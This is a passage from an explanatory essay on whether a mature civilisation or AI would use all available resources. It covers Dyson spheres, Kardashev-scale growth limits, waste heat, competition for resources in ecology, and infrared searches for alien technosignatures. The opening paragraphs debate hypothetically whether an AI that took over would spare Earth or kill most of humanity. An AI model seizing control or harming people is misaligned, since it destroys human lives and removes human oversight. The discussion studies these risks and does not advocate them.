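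Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that he found such concern natural. Few people would kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy could hold far more happiness. A sunlit Earth would count as allocated, like a wild planet that its owner is fond of, so the disagreement is about the AI's values, not the zero-spare claim.

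Humans also might not be the only ones asking. The essayist Gwern imagined people begging a far more advanced AI to spare the Earth. The AI replies that all the earlier generations of AI would then want an Earth too, and asks why humans have a better claim. The AI could easily give up enough sunlight to grant a million such requests, which would take less than 0.05% of the Sun's output. But if each one delayed the AI by a month, together they would delay it by more than 80,000 years.

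Others replied that humans have a special claim because they started the process that led to the AI. Humans also already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them, whereas it could ignore most of the minds it might create. These would be good reasons for an AI that cared about history or about existing creatures, but not for an indifferent one.

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expected AI to kill either almost everyone or almost no one. People who learned that industry was about to boil the oceans would fight back, and either they would stop the AI early or it would wipe them out to end the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people not to exterminate them, but too little to prevent the deaths. This reader put the chance that AI would kill between 1% and 99% of humanity at 8%, and expected about 89% of people to die if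 AI took over.

That estimate treats the survivors as a threat for as long as they can resist. If Shulman is right that guarding people takes little energy, an AI with a slight preference for keeping them alive could guard them instead of killing them. But it would have to be strong enough to guard them already, before the fighting began, and a weaker AI in a race with others might not be.

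## What growth trends, ecosystems and the sky show

Nobody has observed a mature civilisation, so any check on the zero-spare claim has to rely on indirect evidence. One approach is to project the growth of human industry until it reaches the limits of the solar system.

### Dyson's sum

Freeman Dyson took this approach in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Because industry develops in a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime, he thought any alien civilisation we observed would almost certainly be millions of years old, with a population as large as its resources allowed. In a solar system like ours, he took those resources to be the Sun's light and the mass of Jupiter. Humanity's use of energy and matter would have to grow by a factor of roughly 10¹² to reach those limits.

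At a growth rate g, growing by a factor F takes ln F / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Time from today's power use to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,395 years | 1,540 years |
| 1% | 2,777 years | 3,070 years |
| 0.1% | 27,600 years | 30,600 years |

Dyson assumed 1% and rounded the answer to 3,000 years. The exact rate hardly affects his argument, because even 30,000 years is very short compared with the life of a star. He calculated that taking Jupiter apart would use 800 years of the Sun's output, and that the material would make a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. He expected any intelligent species to be living in such a shell within a few thousand years of developing industry, "barring accidents". He said this may have happened elsewhere, but didn't argue that it would happen here.

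The calculation of how soon a civilisation would use up the Sun's light assumes steady growth, which can't last for ever. About 2,400 years after finishing its shell, a civilisation growing by 1% a year would need all the starlight in the Milky Way, and nobody could cross the galaxy in that time. The dispute is over how much will be left unused when growth slows.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev built a similar assumption into his scale of civilisations in 1964. He wanted to know how powerful a signal aliens could send, so he ranked them by energy use. A Type II civilisation uses the output of its star and a Type III that of its galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) points out that his Type I was close to the Earth's level at the time, though later writers usually take it to mean all the sunlight that reaches a planet. A common modern version turns the types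 into a continuous scale,

K = (1/10) × log₁₀(P / 10⁶ watts)

where P is the power a civilisation uses. This puts humanity at about 0.73 and the Sun's output at about 2.06. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) estimates that 1% growth would take us to Type I in roughly 600 years.

According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), Kardashev assumed that human energy use would keep growing by 1% a year. So far it has grown faster, averaging 2.6% a year since 1850 and about 2% since 1965, according to *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024).

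### Reasons growth might stop sooner

To find out whether a telescope could detect an alien civilisation's solar panels, Kopparapu and colleagues estimated how many panels it would need. They assumed panels supply 5.4 watts per square metre of land. At that rate, panels on 2.4% of the Earth's land would have met all of humanity's energy needs in 2022. They then used an earlier finding that human well-being may stop improving once energy use reaches about 75 gigajoules per person per year, or a steady 2.4 kilowatts. Ten billion people living at that level would need panels on 3% of the land, and 30 billion would need 8.9%.

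Those 30 billion people would use about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. Even if solar panels covered 23% of the land, an 8-metre space telescope 33 light years away would still need several hundred hours to detect the panels. Kopparapu and colleagues suggest that a civilisation with a stable population may have little need to expand, and that galaxy-spanning civilisations may not exist.

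The calculation makes it plausible that people could live well without a Dyson sphere, but it doesn't show that nobody would build one. It counts only the energy people need for their own lives, and their other ambitions could require far more.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* compares ten scenarios for the Earth in a thousand years' time with the most energy that anyone could get from starlight in the same region of space. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues had built the scenarios by combining political, economic, social and technological possibilities, discarding the combinations that were inconsistent, and working out what technology each remaining world would have. The limit is approximately

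E = 10^13.4 × R^1.5 joules a year

where R is the radius of the region in metres. All ten scenarios fall below it. Two use less energy than we do now, and seven use between 1.3 and 33 times as much. The tenth uses about 17,000 times as much, which is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

This is weaker evidence against Dyson than it seems. A civilisation growing at 1% a year, exactly as he assumed, would use about 21,000 times as much energy after a thousand years, which is also far below the limit. The highest scenario is close to that path. The other nine do depart from it, growing by at most 0.35% a year on average. But researchers judged these scenarios to be self-consistent, and nine out of ten doesn't mean a 90% probability.

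A civilisation might also stop growing because its planet overheats. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model a planet that has to radiate away both the sunlight it absorbs and the waste heat from its industry. If industry gives off Q watts per square metre, the surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises by the fraction

(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre for the Earth, and A is the share that the planet reflects, about 0.3. Humanity's Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre. A Q of about 20 would warm the Earth by 6°C, which some models suggest could cause biodiversity to collapse. A Q of about 170 would warm it by 42°C, enough for the planet to start losing its water. At 1% growth a year, we would reach the first level in about 630 years and the second in about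 840.

Solar power would delay the warming, because most of the sunlight it uses would have heated the planet anyway. But dark panels also absorb light the ground would have reflected. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C.

Balbi and Lingam put the ceiling for a planet at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This seems too low, because their own formula gives less than 1°C of warming at that level. The 6°C and 42°C limits correspond to about 1.0 and 1.1 on the scale, or roughly 500 and 4,300 times humanity's present power use.

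Even the higher figure is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the ceiling would rule out a Dyson sphere for a species that couldn't leave its planet. A species that could leave would have a strong reason to, and Balbi and Lingam count expansion into space among the possible outcomes, along with collapse and slower growth. Industry would have to start moving off the Earth about a fifth of the way through Dyson's timetable for reaching the sphere.

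### One group that keeps growing

Even if nearly everyone stops growing, a small group that keeps growing could end up with most of the resources. Suppose a group starts with a ten-millionth of a civilisation's energy use and increases its use by 1% a year, while everyone else's stays the same. After about 1,600 years, the group uses more than everyone else combined.

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, describes the same selection effect as at Hanson's frontier, but among civilisations across the whole universe. Most of them might stay at home, but the few that expand aggressively would control nearly everything. A civilisation could start expanding with just one self-reproducing probe, if its instructions were good enough.

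The majority could stop such a group while it was small, so the argument works only if they choose not to or if the group has already left. The majority would also have plenty of time to decide, because after 800 years the group in the example would still use only about 0.03% as much energy as everyone else.

A civilisation could also control nearly everything without using it all. In Olson's scenarios, the expanding civilisations convert 1% to 5% of the universe's matter into radiation. Olson assumes they can't control dark matter, which makes up about five-sixths of the total, so 5% of all matter is nearly a third of what they might be able to use.

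### Plants, algae and farmland

Living things have competed for sunlight for about three billion years, and selection has favoured whatever reproduced fastest. They have spread over almost all of the Earth's surface, yet plants and algae turn less than a thousandth of the sunlight the planet intercepts into new growth. In theory, most crops could store up to about 4.6% of the sunlight that falls on them, and maize and similar plants up to about 6%.

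Much of the shortfall occurs because desert plants lack water and algae in much of the open ocean lack nitrogen or iron. An extra joule of sunlight wouldn't help them grow, so λ for light is zero, even though they would multiply without limit if they could. A mature civilisation could similarly have energy to spare if it ran out of something essential that it couldn't make or replace. This is less likely the better its technology is at substituting one resource for another.

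Competitors don't use up even the scarce resource completely. The ecologist David Tilman showed that when several species compete for one limiting nutrient, the winner is the species that can survive on the least of it. In a simple version of his model, a population grows at the rate rR/(K + R) and dies at the rate m, where R is the amount of nutrient left in the water, r is the fastest possible growth rate, and K is the amount of nutrient at which growth is half as fast as that. Growth and death balance when the nutrient falls to

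R* = mK / (r − m)

Suppose r is 1 per day, m is 0.25 per day and K is 3 units. The population grows until only 1 unit of nutrient is left. An otherwise identical rival species with a K of 1.5 units can keep growing until only 0.5 units are left, so the first species dies out. Tilman and his colleagues found support for the model in experiments with diatoms, which are single-celled algae.

R* stays above zero because the resource that remains is too little to support another competitor, which is also why Gordon's fishing boats leave some fish in the sea. But R* can be very low. If the first species cut its death rate to a hundredth of the original, it would leave less than 0.01 units. A mature civilisation with very durable machines might also leave very little.

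Human economies also leave a good deal unused. In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (2013), Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated how much of the plant growth on land people either harvest or prevent by changing how the land is used. The share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Over the same period, the population quadrupled and economic output grew 17-fold. Better farming let people get much more from each hectare, so the efficiency drive partly substituted for the acquisition drive.

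People sometimes stop using land altogether. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and farms lost their state subsidies, farmers abandoned tens of millions of hectares. Most of this land still had an owner, but its crops no longer covered the cost of fuel, fertiliser and labour. Farmers later ploughed some of it again when grain prices rose.

These cases all fit the rule that users stop where the next unit isn't worth the effort of getting it. They don't show where a mature civilisation would stop, because it could need far less effort to get each unit. For example, it could build a pipeline to bring iron to the open ocean, which algae can't do.

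### Looking for waste heat in other galaxies

A civilisation that used most of its galaxy's starlight should be visible from far away. Dyson noted that his shell would radiate as much power as the star inside it, in infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 microns (a hundredth of a millimetre). If a civilisation had surrounded many stars with such shells, its galaxy would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared.

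*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for such galaxies among about 100,000 in images from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a space telescope that mapped the whole sky. The search used a method that Jason Wright's team had published the year before. The researchers removed false detections and nearby objects, partly by inspecting some 76,000 images by eye, which left 563 unusually red sources. No galaxy was converting more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half. Those 50 probably have natural explanations, because dust in galaxies that are forming many stars produces the same kind of glow. But the search could have missed a civilisation using 40% of its galaxy's light.

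Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set much lower limits on waste heat in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. For each of 19,617 galaxies, they calculated how much waste heat there could be if alien technology produced all the light in WISE's two longest-wavelength bands. For waste heat at 300 kelvin, the typical limit was 1.8% of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

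Huang and colleagues then worked out how common such civilisations could be. If a fraction f of galaxies contained one that the survey could detect, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when f is 3/N. They conclude that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 converts 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at around 300 kelvin.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, point out that these percentages compare every galaxy with the Milky Way instead of with its own starlight. They also object that Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or a feeding black hole, even though a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have similar colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that including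 those galaxies barely changes their limits on how common such civilisations could be.

Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each one using its brightness in 24 bands. In their model, any energy that collectors emit as infrared must be missing from the starlight. In 1,419 trials with artificial signals, they could detect collectors that absorbed as little as 4% to 5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. They could explain the light from all the real galaxies without any alien waste heat.

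| Search | Galaxies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | None converts more than 85% of its starlight, and at most 50 convert more than half |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | At most 0.016% convert 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Fewer than 2.6% have collectors covering 25% of their starlight |

These surveys can detect only active use, not guarded stars or fuel saved for a colder universe. They could also miss a civilisation that used only small stars. The astronomer Brian Lacki has noted that small stars are the most numerous and longest-lived, but most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars. A civilisation could therefore surround most of the stars in its galaxy and intercept only a small part of the light.

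Very cold waste heat is also hard for WISE to detect. In 2016, Lacki searched Planck satellite data for galaxies completely enclosed by collectors only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background, and found none among about three million. The search did not rule out partly enclosed galaxies with cold collectors, though such collectors would need an enormous surface area to radiate the heat.

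### What became of the Dyson sphere candidates

Searches of individual stars in our own galaxy have produced a few candidates. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues reported seven from Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University that covered about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Project Hephaistos* that the infrared light would fit collectors at 100 to 275 kelvin that capture 7% to 17% of each star's output. They added three similar stars and found that all ten looked like ordinary M dwarfs. The stars they could examine in detail showed no sign of being young enough to have the dusty discs that often surround new stars.

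The infrared light seems to come from distant galaxies. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the candidates, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star appears about one arcsecond from a galaxy on the sky, and WISE had blurred the two together. Even Webb could not have separated a star from collectors around it, because they would have been too close together. At 15 microns, star D supplies only about 2% of the light and the galaxy supplies the rest.

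In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) used older images to check where the candidates' infrared light was coming from. Radio observations had already traced candidate G's to a background galaxy. Ren and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in B and C, suggestive signs in A and marginal ones in H and J. Their method found no obvious problem with D, E, F or I, but the Webb telescope then found a galaxy beside D and another beside E, so the remaining two, F and I, may well turn out the same way.

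The original team had expected few such coincidences because of a mistake. They estimated that a given star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying close to a suitable galaxy. They applied this only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because there was a galaxy behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because the original team's other checks would have removed many of them, but they think faint dusty galaxies could account for all seven original candidates.

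Even if all the candidates had been genuine, they would have been poor examples of civilisations that use every available resource, because their collectors would have left more than 80% of each star's light unused.

### What an empty sky can tell us

A survey can find nothing because civilisations leave starlight unused, or because there are no civilisations there. If n galaxies in a survey each have a mature civilisation spread throughout them, and a fraction p of those civilisations use enough starlight to be detected, the expected number of detections is n × p. Finding none therefore puts an upper limit on n × p, but not on p alone.

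If one galaxy in ten contained such a civilisation, Huang and colleagues' sample would include about 1,960 such galaxies, and p would probably be below 0.15%. That would make it hard to believe that mature civilisations usually use all their starlight. If only one galaxy in a million contained one, the search would have a 98% chance of finding none, even if every such civilisation used all the light it could.

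*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) gives a reason why we might see nothing even if such civilisations hold much of the universe. The paper models "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they take, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. An observer who evolves independently must therefore do so where no grabby civilisation has reached.

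If the grabby civilisations move fast, such an observer is unlikely to see them coming. A frontier that starts D light years away and moves at a fraction v of light speed becomes visible only D × (1/v − 1) years before it arrives. Ignoring the expansion of space, one that starts a billion light years away gives a billion years' warning at half the speed of light, but only about ten million at 0.99 of light speed. Olson points out that the first probes may arrive long before anyone builds something visible from a distance. If that delay were ten million years, the faster frontier would give almost no warning.

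Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The empty sky isn't a successful prediction of their model, because they used our not seeing aliens to estimate how fast the frontiers move. They also assume that grabby civilisations change how their territory looks, which a civilisation could do by using every star or only a tenth of them. We would be unlikely to see them in either case, so we can't infer from the empty sky how many stars they use.

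A detection would tell us much more. If astronomers found collectors capturing a fifth of a galaxy's starlight, they would know that at least one civilisation had wanted that much. They could then map the collectors. If every star in one region had collectors and the stars elsewhere had none, the civilisation was probably still expanding when the light left. If it had spread across the whole galaxy and was taking only a fifth of the light everywhere, it might have decided this was enough.
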